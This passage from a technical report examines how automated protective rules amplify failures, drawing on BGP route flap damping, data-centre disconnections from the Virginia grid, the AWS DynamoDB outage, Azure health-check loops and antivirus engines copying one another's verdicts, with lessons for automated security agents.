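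| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Updates left, compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 13.16% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 89% |

The old threshold removed nearly half of all updates, but it did so by suppressing about one address block in eight. A threshold of 6,000 suppresses 90% fewer blocks and still removes about a fifth of the updates. Pelsser and colleagues also suggested a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without acting on them, so that an operator can see which routes a setting would have cut off. A company could test a security agent the same way before allowing it to disconnect partners.

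The standard told manufacturers not to change their default settings, because a change could disrupt networks that relied on them. Each operator therefore had to find out about the problem and adjust its own routers.

Gray and colleagues later checked how many had done so. In spring 2020 they repeatedly announced and withdrew test addresses from seven sites, as often as every minute, for two hours at a time, then paused with the route available. If a network on the path used damping, the announcements stopped getting through partway through the two hours, and the route returned only some time into the pause. They could usually identify the network responsible by comparing many overlapping paths.

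They found damping in at least 9.1% of the networks they measured. The true share may be higher, because the test could not detect providers that applied damping only to their customers. Replies from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60% of those using damping still had the manufacturers' old settings, 18 years after the discovery of the flaw. No newer measurement seems to have replaced this one. In March 2026, randy (2026), a contributor to a network operators' mailing list, still cited it for the current figure.

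Many companies would probably leave a security agent on its default settings too. Security vendors can often change those settings remotely, which would make fixing them much faster than it was for damping. The same ability also let CrowdStrike's faulty update spread widely in 2024.

### Malformed messages and dropped connections

The second rule concerns errors in the messages between routers. Neighbouring routers exchange routes over a lasting connection called a session. Each route comes with extra information, called attributes, such as the list of networks on the path. Engineers can add new kinds of attribute to BGP, and a router that does not recognise one can pass it on unread. This lets some networks adopt a new feature before others have upgraded.

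A router that found a malformed attribute had to close the session and discard every route learned through that session. According to Bortzmeyer (2015), in *RFC 7606 : Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, the reasoning was that if a neighbour sends corrupt data, nothing else it sends can be trusted. This is reasonable if the neighbour wrote the bad message. But a neighbour that did not understand the attribute may only have forwarded it, and the router would then cut off a network that had not caused the error, while the source continued unaffected.

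On 27 August 2010, an experiment accidentally triggered this rule. Researchers at Duke University were designing a more secure version of BGP that would carry certificates in a new attribute. They asked RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to announce a route with a similar attribute. According to Romijn's *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, before announcing the route, RIPE NCC's staff checked the researchers' software and sent the announcement through a second router program to catch any violation of the protocol. They found none, because the announcement was valid.

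They began to announce the route from Amsterdam and Groningen at 08:41 UTC. The attribute was unusually large (3,000 bytes, according to Romijn), and no network had announced one of its kind before. Because of a bug, some Cisco models corrupted the attribute before passing it on. Neighbouring routers detected the corruption and closed their sessions, as the rule required. RIPE NCC withdrew the route at 09:08, as planned, and only then learned of the trouble.

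Routing updates had risen to as much as 20 times their usual rate. At the peak, 1.4% of the internet's address blocks (almost 4,500) were changing more than 100 times in five minutes, compared with less than 0.1% normally. About 0.5% of address blocks, beyond the usual number, became completely unreachable. Most had returned to normal about 20 minutes after the experiment ended.

Cisco fixed the bug and called the announcement "not malicious" in an advisory quoted in Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010). One critic told Nextgov it would be "foolhardy" to try anything similar again. RIPE NCC did not give up such experiments, but in *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) it promised to give advance notice of them.

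The quick recovery suggests that the closed sessions did not cause many others to close. Routers closed sessions mainly because the corrupt message reached them, so this was largely the spread of a bad signal, and removing the signal ended it. Damping is better evidence that responses can amplify a disturbance. The closed sessions still show how a protective rule can make a bad signal far more damaging, since a network could lose thousands of good routes because of one faulty one.

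Five years later, *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015), a standard known as RFC 7606, corrected the rule. A router should now usually keep the session open and remove only the routes in the malformed message, leaving the neighbour's other routes in place. For some errors, it can discard just the faulty attribute and keep the route.

A similar disruption happened anyway on 20 May 2025. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025) reconstructs it from the records of bgp.tools, a service that collects routing data. At about 07:00 UTC, a network, probably one of two Asian carriers, announced a route with an attribute that was meant only for use inside a single network and contained only zeros. Many routers correctly filtered it out. Juniper routers kept their own sessions open but passed the faulty attribute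 on, and Arista routers that received it closed their sessions.

An Arista customer that relied on a carrier with Juniper equipment could have lost internet access for up to ten minutes. About 100 networks appear to have had problems, and the rate of routing messages that bgp.tools received rose from 20,000–30,000 a second to more than 150,000. Logs that operators compared in Simon's *BGP malformed update/attribute list* show that the effect depended heavily on the equipment. Two logs, one on British time and one from Denver, recorded the bad attribute in the same second, but the first network lost a session while the second discarded the attribute and kept running.

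Using several vendors would not have prevented this, because the problem arose between products that handled the same error differently. Juniper's routers were protected but left the next network at risk. If just one of them had checked the attribute properly, its neighbours would have been safe. Testing either product alone could easily have missed the problem, since neither vendor controls what its customers connect to.

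### Separate owners, short outages

These incidents resemble the supply-chain example more closely than the market episodes do. The networks belonged to independent organisations, often competitors, and their routers acted automatically to protect them. A single withdrawal, a valid announcement or an attribute full of zeros was enough to trigger an incident. The evidence for damping is also better than the evidence for the flash crash, because researchers could send the same withdrawal through the same simulated network with the rule switched on and off, which showed that the rule alone caused the difference between 30 seconds and an hour.

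The damage was usually brief, partly because the effects of both rules are temporary. A penalty fades without anyone's approval, and routers can reopen a closed session automatically. But in the markets in 2010, many firms that had paused their systems waited for people to decide when to return. A security agent that revokes a partner's credentials may also leave them revoked until an engineer restores them. Giving each containment action an expiry time would copy the most useful feature of damping, although an attacker could wait for the action to expire.

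Spare capacity also helped. In August 2010, two of the name servers that direct traffic to France's .fr websites became almost unreachable, but the other five showed no effects, so users would have noticed at most a short delay. Most Cisco routers in 2010 either did not have the bug or never received the attribute, and most networks in 2025 did not have the vulnerable combination of Juniper and Arista equipment.

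Each operator saw only its own sessions, but engineers could also consult public collectors, which had been recording routing messages from hundreds of networks for years. Mao and colleagues used these records to search for signs of the flaw, and benjojo used them to narrow the source of the 2025 message to two carriers within a week. No equivalent public record exists of which companies' security agents have disconnected one another, so a flaw like the one in damping could go unnoticed for much longer.

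## Automatic failover in Virginia in 2024 and at Amazon in 2025

In July 2024, data centres in Virginia using about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, dropped off the electricity grid. Their backup power systems had treated one failure as several, much as routers with damping often did. This was a failover, an automatic switch from something that seems to be failing to a backup. Failover protects its owner but can change conditions for everyone else.

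### Three voltage dips in a minute

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt power line, which Reuters (2025) identified as Dominion Energy's Ox-Possum line near Fairfax, Virginia. The failure caused a short circuit. Dominion's equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then automatically reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch touching a wire, so reconnecting the line usually works. This fault was permanent, so each attempt fed the short circuit again and cut the voltage in the surrounding area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

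The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident. The times below come from its *Incident Review*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Seconds after the fault | Cause of the voltage dip | Length of the dip (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Surge protector fails | 42 | 1 |
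| 0.5 | Both ends of the line reconnect | 66 | 2 |
| 15.9 | First end reconnects | 58 | 3 |
| 21.3 | Second end reconnects | 50 | 4 |
| 76.2 | First end reconnects | 66 | 2 |
| 81.7 | Second end reconnects | 59 | 2 |

The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total. Data centres have batteries to cover such dips, and many switch back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But their owners told NERC that some backup systems also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, these systems move the whole site to backup power and keep it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. This rule makes sense if repeated dips are a warning of a longer outage, because the batteries can run a site only briefly and the generators need time to start.

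About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Other backup designs probably account for much of the rest of the lost demand. Some switch to a flywheel and a diesel engine at the first dip, and usually need a person to switch them back.

The rule to retry and the rule to disconnect after several disturbances were each reasonable, but together they turned one broken part into a large loss of demand. A small change to either would have prevented most of that loss. No minute contained more than four dips, so a threshold of five would have kept the counting systems connected. Alternatively, if Dominion's equipment had waited just over a minute before its second round of attempts and kept the later intervals unchanged, no minute would have contained more than two dips. The line would then have taken longer to restore after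 some ordinary faults. NERC now advises utilities to consider such losses of demand when they configure automatic reconnection.

*Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), traces the lost demand to about 60 data-centre load points at 25 to 30 substations. One site may have several load points, so the number of separate data centres could be lower. The largest individual loss was 85 megawatts, which would have caused no difficulty by itself. The sites could disconnect together without communicating because the voltage dips reached all of them at almost the same moment and many used the same rule.

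The POWER Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* discusses why so many data centres used the same rule. Shalin Savalia, who wrote it and designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that companies copied standard designs from one campus to the next and nobody coordinated those designs with the way utilities reconnect lines, though no individual setting was wrong. The servers kept running through the transfer, so a data centre's own records would not have shown a problem.

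*Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti and colleagues, 2026) calls the event a "cascading disconnection". *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) describes it as a single fault that triggered independent protection systems at once. The second description fits the evidence better, because most of the lost demand disconnected at the third voltage dip and NERC does not report that any site reacted to another's disconnection. This was mainly a common-cause failure, like the CrowdStrike outage nine days later, except that the common cause was a rule each owner had adopted separately.

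The grid withstood the loss of demand. Generation exceeded the remaining demand, so the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off voltage-support equipment to lower it.

### The second wave of July 2026

The same area had a larger event on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure put another 230,000-volt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. According to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of so much demand raised the voltage, and in response data centres using another 1,099 megawatts left the grid too. This was a real cascade between separately operated sites, because the first group's protective response triggered the second's.

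The first wave was 2,970 megawatts and the second was 1,099, a feedback gain of about 0.37. At a constant gain, a third wave of about 400 megawatts would have followed, and the total would eventually have approached 4,700. PJM describes no third wave. It puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some sites in the first group returned to the grid before the second group left it. The findings are preliminary, so 0.37 is a rough figure.

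The gain may also depend on the size of the first wave. Losing 1,500 megawatts in 2024 raised the voltage, but apparently not enough to cause more load to disconnect, whereas losing twice as much in 2026 did. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called the 2026 event the largest load transfer PJM had experienced. Two events cannot show where the threshold lies, but they suggest that a system can absorb one disturbance without a chain of responses and still produce one when the next disturbance is larger.

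Dominion now asks large customers to stay connected through several reconnection attempts of about 50 to 70 milliseconds each, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026). That would cover a sequence much like the one in 2024. Texas introduced its own rules for staying connected on 1 August 2026. PJM (2026) sent a proposal to the federal regulator on 16 November, and NERC submitted a separate one the same month, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). But PJM does not expect NERC's minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027.

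*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that many data centres still count voltage dips. Staying connected lets the disturbance reach further into the building, and Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot withstand it. Nor is it ideal for the grid, because a data centre that stays on draws roughly constant power, and so more current as the voltage falls.

Talukdar and colleagues tested a different rule, based on how deep each dip is, how long it lasts and how quickly the voltage recovers, instead of on a count of three dips. In a simulation of the 2024 dips, a data centre with a large battery returned to its normal demand within 100 milliseconds of the voltage recovering. Four of the seven researchers work for Verrus, the company whose system they tested. The simulation also covered only one site, so it cannot show how dozens would behave together.

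### An empty address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB's main record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn names into numerical addresses, was empty.

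AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automation emptied DynamoDB's list of addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly creates new lists. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. Each runs in a different group of data centres so that the work can continue if one group fails.

That night, one Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied one of the latest and began deleting those that were far out of date. Just then, the first Enactor wrote its old list over the new one. The second Enactor deleted the old list, although it was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying a new list, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

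As in Virginia, two sensible rules together caused a failure: "keep trying until the update succeeds" and "delete old lists". The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the program acted on it. A security agent could make the same error if it decided to isolate a server and then waited several minutes for another program to carry out the order.

The main events, in Pacific time, were as follows.

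| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses, but new virtual machines still fail to start |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages the physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Some new machines start, but their network settings arrive late |
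| 5:30 a.m. | Customers begin to see connection errors on some load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings arrive on time again |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends for most services |

The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, including nearly 12 after engineers had restored the addresses. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls a failure metastable when its effects persist after the original fault is gone. The usual example is a retry storm, in which customers repeat unanswered requests and so keep the server too busy to answer. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces such failures to a loop in which the workload grows while the capacity to handle it shrinks.

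AWS's server-management system got into a loop of this kind. It holds a temporary lease on each physical server, which it renews by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the first failure. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before it could finish them.

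Suppose such a system can handle 100 renewals a minute, and each attempt expires after ten minutes. The system can clear a queue of 1,000 in time, but in a queue of 5,000, the last 4,000 attempts expire before their turn and go to the back of the queue as new ones. If the system still spends time on the expired attempts, the new ones will also expire before it reaches them, and no more renewals will succeed. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They broke the loop by limiting new work and restarting machines to empty the queues.

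An AWS repair routine prolonged the outage for some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service. When the credentials of Redshift's machines expired, the routine tried to replace the machines. No replacements could start, so the affected databases were stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the record became empty.

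### When the remaining servers look faulty too

AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers, depend on automatic health checks to take machines out of service if they seem faulty. On the morning of 20 October, the checking system was putting new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some healthy machines failed a check, so the system removed them, then restored them when they passed the next one. Some then failed again.

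This constant switching overloaded the checking system, so its checks ran late. The delays triggered a larger failover, which took capacity out of service for customers who had spread their load balancers across several groups of data centres to be safer. Connections failed where the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic. AWS's monitoring had detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off the automatic failover until 9:36. The healthy machines then returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

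Removing a suspect machine doesn't remove its work. If n servers each run at a fraction u of their capacity, and a load balancer removes k of them, the load on each remaining server becomes

un / (n − k).

The table shows the result for ten servers.

| Servers removed | Load on each remaining server, starting at 85% | Load on each remaining server, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 60% |
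| 1 | 94% | 67% |
| 2 | 106% | 75% |
| 3 | 121% | 86% |
| 4 | 142% | 100% |
| 5 | 170% | 120% |

At 85% load, the group can lose one server without much trouble, but losing two leaves the other eight with more work than they can handle. They respond slowly, so a health check that waits only a second for a reply may mark them as faulty too. If it removes a third server, the load on the remaining seven rises to 121%, which makes further removals more likely. The feedback gain is therefore close to zero for the first removal and can exceed 1 after the second. A company that had only lost one server at a time would have no record of this effect.

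Removing broken servers is still the better choice, as long as the health check doesn't then mistake overload on the remaining servers for a fault. If two of the ten servers are broken and still receive their share of requests, 20% of requests fail. If the load balancer removes them, the other eight can handle all but about 6% of requests. But if the check is wrong about the first two servers, as AWS's checks sometimes were, removing them brings no benefit.

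AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. If ten servers were each running at 85% of capacity, a limit of one removal would keep the other nine at 94%, however many failed the check. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the timing flaw and added protection against applying incorrect lists. It promised to test how the server-management system recovers from this kind of collapse, and to limit incoming work to the network-settings system according to the length of the queue. These measures address only the parts of the chain that AWS controls, so customers would still need enough spare capacity to survive a legitimate failover.

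Microsoft had a clearer case of the same loop on 29 September 2026, in a Swedish region of its Azure cloud that serves OpenAI's models, among others. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a routine software update cleared stored data at a busy time of day, and traffic to a supporting service rose to about 20 times its normal level. The service's machines ran out of network connections. Their health check required a database connection, so they failed it and restarted automatically. This left fewer machines to do the work while other services retried their failed requests.

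Engineers confirmed that the database was healthy and tried adding machines and computing power, but neither solved the problem. At 3:40 p.m. UTC they changed the health check so it no longer depended on a remote connection. The restarts stopped, and the service recovered within 18 minutes, after almost six hours of disruption. This is good evidence that the health check was prolonging the outage, which the initial surge had started.

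A security agent could start the same process by isolating two of a login service's ten servers. The other eight would slow down under the extra load, and partners' security agents might mistake the delays for a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic. If those agents then blocked the login service, its customers would lose access to the eight servers that still worked.

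### Azure's defence against a flood of traffic

On 30 July 2024, after a denial-of-service attack, many customers could not reach Microsoft services that depend on Azure. Microsoft told customers, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that initial investigations suggested an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". The incident seems highly relevant to security agents because a security system made the problem worse.

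Microsoft's preliminary review, which Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* reproduces, gives a different account. The attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and the automatic defence handled it with minimal effect on customers. The outage began at 11:45, while the defence was returning traffic to its normal route. A local power cut prevented one European site from updating its routes, so traffic within Europe kept passing through the protection system. Microsoft says this alone would have done no harm. But an unrelated configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe through the European protection system, and the combined load caused congestion.

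Customers in several regions then had slow or failed connections. Microsoft fixed most of the problem by 13:58, but a few customers had occasional trouble until 19:43. The harm came from shifting traffic onto a system that could not carry it, just when the defence was supposed to be ending its intervention. On this account, the defence did not overreact to the attack, and security systems did not react to one another in a chain, so the incident is weaker evidence for a security cascade than the first statement suggests.

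Companies that test whether a security agent can isolate a machine also need to test whether it can reconnect the machine while something else is broken. Microsoft corrected the configuration so that a similar problem in one region would not spread to others. It also promised better monitoring for cases in which its control system cannot reach the protection service but the service is still handling traffic. A security agent could end up in the same position if it cut the connection its owner uses to control it.

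## Antivirus engines that copy one another's verdicts

Antivirus vendors can repeat one another's mistakes because they copy one another's conclusions, much as many data centres in Virginia went wrong in the same way because companies had copied the same designs. A security agent that treats agreement between several products as confirmation may then isolate a machine because of a single error.

### How verdicts travel

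An antivirus engine is the part of a security product that examines a file and gives a verdict, usually "malicious" or "harmless". Since 2004, VirusTotal, a service Google now owns, has let anyone upload a suspicious file and compare the verdicts of many engines. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) counts 76 engines from 72 vendors.

Antivirus companies let VirusTotal use their engines and receive new malware samples in exchange, according to VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016). If an engine seems to have missed a malicious file, VirusTotal sends the file to that engine's vendor, which can then see that competitors have flagged it. Verdicts on websites spread even faster, because VirusTotal immediately shows when a contributing company adds a web address to its blocklist.

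Some antivirus products also share a detection engine. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. A company that runs two of them might treat their verdicts as independent when both come mostly from the same engine.

Vendors have good reason to look at one another's verdicts. By 2010 they faced tens of thousands of new malware variants a day, far more than their analysts could examine by hand. ESET's *Man Myth Malware Multi Scanning* (2011) describes how a lab might look more closely at files that several scanners had flagged. This saves work without spreading errors, as long as somebody actually studies the files.

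Product tests gave vendors a worse reason to copy. According to *On the way to better testing*, an early 2010 article on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, magazines liked cheap tests with huge collections of files. Testers could check only some of the files, so they judged the rest partly by which engines had flagged them. If ten engines flagged a harmless file and an eleventh did not, the eleventh would appear to have missed malware. Its vendor could improve the product's score by copying the mistake.

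### Kaspersky's ten false detections

A German computer magazine tested how far such copying went. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to label it malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files for a press event in Moscow. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten falsely labelled files. Kaspersky's account gives no results for the other ten, which could have shown how many engines would have flagged such files anyway. Kaspersky acknowledges that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules of thumb for spotting suspicious features in unfamiliar files.

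ESET, a Kaspersky competitor that had flagged none of the files, criticised the experiment at the time. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published on ESET's site, points out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the ten files, and that another flagged all ten but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. So "up to 14" is a maximum and does not mean that 14 companies copied everything.

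At least two products later flagged a trivial new program built with the same compiler, the tool that turns written code into a working program. ESET also raised the more worrying possibility that those products might have learned from Kaspersky's false labels to distrust the compiler's output. If so, the error had spread to files that Kaspersky had never labelled.

Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, ran a similar test but did not flag the test files itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained what they were. Seven products flagged them immediately, and half of the products did a week later. This suggests that ordinary errors can spread too, but the account relies on Sharov's memory of a test more than three years earlier, and some products may have made the mistake independently.

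Kaspersky and ESET soon resolved most of their differences. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a researcher from each company agreed that false positives could "cascade from one vendor to another". They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never recommended using it instead of checking a file.

### The spread of a wrong name

Better evidence of copying came from an accident later in 2010. The Spanish vendor Panda had published a harmless file for customers to test their connection to its servers. Panda's product deliberately flagged the file to show that the connection worked. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists how other engines then treated the file.

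On 20 March, Kaspersky's engine wrongly identified the file as Bredolab, a real but unrelated type of malware. By 15 May, 22 more engines had flagged the file, and 14 of them used a name containing "Bredolab". Two engines could wrongly flag the same file for unrelated reasons, but they would be unlikely to choose the same wrong name out of thousands, so the shared name indicates which engines copied the verdict.

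The 22 engines made fewer than 22 separate decisions, because three of them belonged to McAfee and two to Trend Micro. It is also unclear who copied whom. Kaspersky had called the file "Bredolab.djl", but two other vendors called it "Bredolab.dmb". One of those two vendors might have copied the other, or both might have used another source.

Copying can amplify an error as well as pass it on. Suppose the first of five vendors flags a file once one other engine has flagged it, the second once two others have, and so on up to five. A single false verdict from a sixth company then leads all five to flag the file, because each new verdict raises the count to the next vendor's threshold. If the second vendor instead requires three other engines, the process stops after the first vendor, with only two engines flagging the file.

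Kaspersky removed its false detection soon after Panda complained. The removal could correct the other products only if their vendors checked the file again.

### Which engines move together

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed verdicts over a much longer period. They selected 14,423 Windows files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, apart from 18 days lost to technical problems, and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines.

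The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. Of these changes, 68% were part of a switch to a new verdict and back, usually within a day. Engine updates accompanied about two-thirds of all changes, but 15% occurred when neither the engine's version nor its update date had changed. A security agent that acts on one engine's new verdict could therefore isolate a machine because of a verdict that the engine reverses within a day.

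Requiring a second engine to agree makes verdicts far more stable. When one flag was enough to call a file malicious, 41.6% of the files changed status at least once during the study, compared with only 3.1% when two flags were required. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, and a mistake that several vendors have copied may be very stable.

To find engines whose verdicts changed together, Zhu and colleagues divided each engine's record for each file into weeks and compared how often the verdict changed in each week and how long it stayed the same. Sixteen engines formed five tight groups. The largest contained BitDefender, ESET and four others, and an average pair in this group had almost identical records for 98% of the files. Another group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines. The engines in each of the other three groups came from the same company or used the same technology.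 With a looser definition of similarity, 28 engines merged into one large group and the other 37 remained ungrouped.

These figures probably overstate how often engines share mistakes. Two engines that label a file harmless every day have identical records for it, even if both are right and neither used the other's verdict.

The researchers therefore also counted how often one engine changed its verdict within seven days of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often followed other engines, but no engine strongly influenced all the others.

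Timing is weaker evidence of copying than a shared wrong name. Zhu and colleagues note that two vendors may both respond to the same outside blocklist, one faster than the other. Some engines also change their verdicts so often that they will frequently seem to follow others by chance. AegisLab changed its verdict 359,221 times, or about 25 times per file. If those changes fell evenly across files and days, it would appear to follow roughly one in five of any other engine's changes within a week without copying any of them.

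The study also shows that engines can share errors without copying. The researchers wrote or chose harmless programs and obfuscated them, scrambling the code to make it hard to analyse. Malware authors do this to avoid detection, and honest companies do it to protect their software from imitators. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 obfuscated programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The 156 harmless programs without obfuscation produced almost no false positives.

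The obfuscated files were new to VirusTotal, so the engines had no earlier verdicts to copy on the first day. Many apparently relied on the same rule of thumb, that scrambled code is suspicious. A ban on copying would not prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, used a far larger collection of 25 million scan reports from 93 engines, covering 2006 to 2016. They measured how often each pair of engines agreed and estimated that direct links, such as licensing, shared ownership or copying, could explain about 61% of that agreement. When they let the links change from month to month, the share rose to an average of 74%.

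The study is better evidence that relationships between engines change over time than that copying is common, and its 61% figure does not mean that engines copied 61% of their verdicts. The method gives each engine a set of strengths and looks for agreement that matches the product of two engines' strengths. But two engines that independently detect 90% and 80% of malicious files will both detect 72% of them, which is also a product. Since the collection consisted of suspected malware, the method could easily classify two competent, independent engines as linked.

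None of these studies gives a reliable rate of copying for the whole industry. A stronger test would upload many pairs of similar harmless files, plant a false verdict on one file in each pair at random, and compare how many engines later flagged each file. Kaspersky's experiment came close to this design but used only 20 files and one source of false verdicts.

### What five matching verdicts are worth

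Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 10,000 are malicious. Each of five engines detects 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A single engine flags 9,000 malicious files and 9,900 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

If the engines err independently, the chance that all five wrongly flag a particular harmless file is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is one in a hundred. The table also includes a case in which the engines usually decide independently but copy one engine's verdict on a random 1% of files.

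| How the engines decide | Malicious files that all five flag | Harmless files that all five flag | Chance that a file flagged by all five is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5,905 | 0.0001 | About 1 in 60 million |
| Independently, but copying on 1% of files | 5,936 | 99 | 1.6% |
| Always copying one engine | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |

If five engines copy a verdict on only one file in a hundred, a unanimous mistake becomes a million times as likely. Independent engines would almost never all be wrong, so when all five are, a shared source is much more likely to be the cause. Trading programs had the same problem in 2013, when many of them relied on one false news report.

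A rule that isolates a machine only when several engines agree protects against independent errors but not copied ones. It needs to count separate sources instead of product names. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does something similar when identifying a file's type of malware. If products with known links give the same label, the tool counts them as one vote. On two test collections it was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier tool, although the researchers also improved other parts of it. The method depends on knowing which products are linked, and the researchers accept that some correlations between products remain poorly understood.

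Scanners that work in different ways have the opposite problem, because they rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal with two other kinds of scanner on skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but in 82% of those cases only one did, and all three flagged just 468. The scanners look for different dangers, so their disagreement does not mean the single flags were wrong. But a security agent that required all three to agree would hardly ever act, and one that acted on any single flag would block more than half of the skills in the study.

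### When a copied verdict triggers containment

A wrong verdict shown on a website does little harm until a product acts on it. In a diary entry for security staff, Johannes Ullrich, who teaches at the SANS Institute, describes how a man named John submitted a program for scanning. Other major antivirus vendors then decided it was malicious. When John's organisation received their updates, its security software began to quarantine the program. John's request for more opinions had led to the quarantine, and a security agent that automatically uploads every unfamiliar file could cause the same result.

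Someone could also plant a false verdict on purpose, as an attacker could by hijacking a threat feed. In 2015 Reuters reported claims by anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had tricked competitors' products into flagging important, harmless files as malicious. The company denied this and, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, described the 2010 test as a "one-time experiment" with useless files.

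Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) describes a scheme to catch false positives earlier by alerting vendors when their products flag files known to be legitimate. This should help with widely used software, but probably not with a program that one company has written for itself, because nobody else knows it is harmless.

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a false verdict spread from one vendor's product to another's and led to automatic blocking at many organisations. The closest is probably an error in Microsoft Defender, which briefly flagged links to Google Search as malicious, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. The error affected Microsoft's own customers, and there is no sign that other products copied it. Copying may have become rarer since 2010, but it would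 also be easy to miss, because customers usually cannot tell where a verdict came from when their software blocks a file.

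## Organisations that cut off a supplier

Cutting a connection affects the organisations at both ends, as the manufacturer's agent does in the supply-chain example, whereas the trouble usually stays inside one company when antivirus software wrongly quarantines a file. Two real incidents, at Change Healthcare in 2024 and Salesloft in 2025, give some idea of the damage. Both began with genuine attacks, and people made most of the decisions over hours or days, so the incidents are better evidence of the effects of disconnecting than of how security agents would behave.

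### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare carries messages between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Pharmacists use it to check whether an insurer will pay for a drug, and hospitals use it to send insurers bills, known as claims. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* (2025) puts its volume at 15 billion transactions a year, touching one in three patient records. The company is part of Optum, UnitedHealth Group's health services business.

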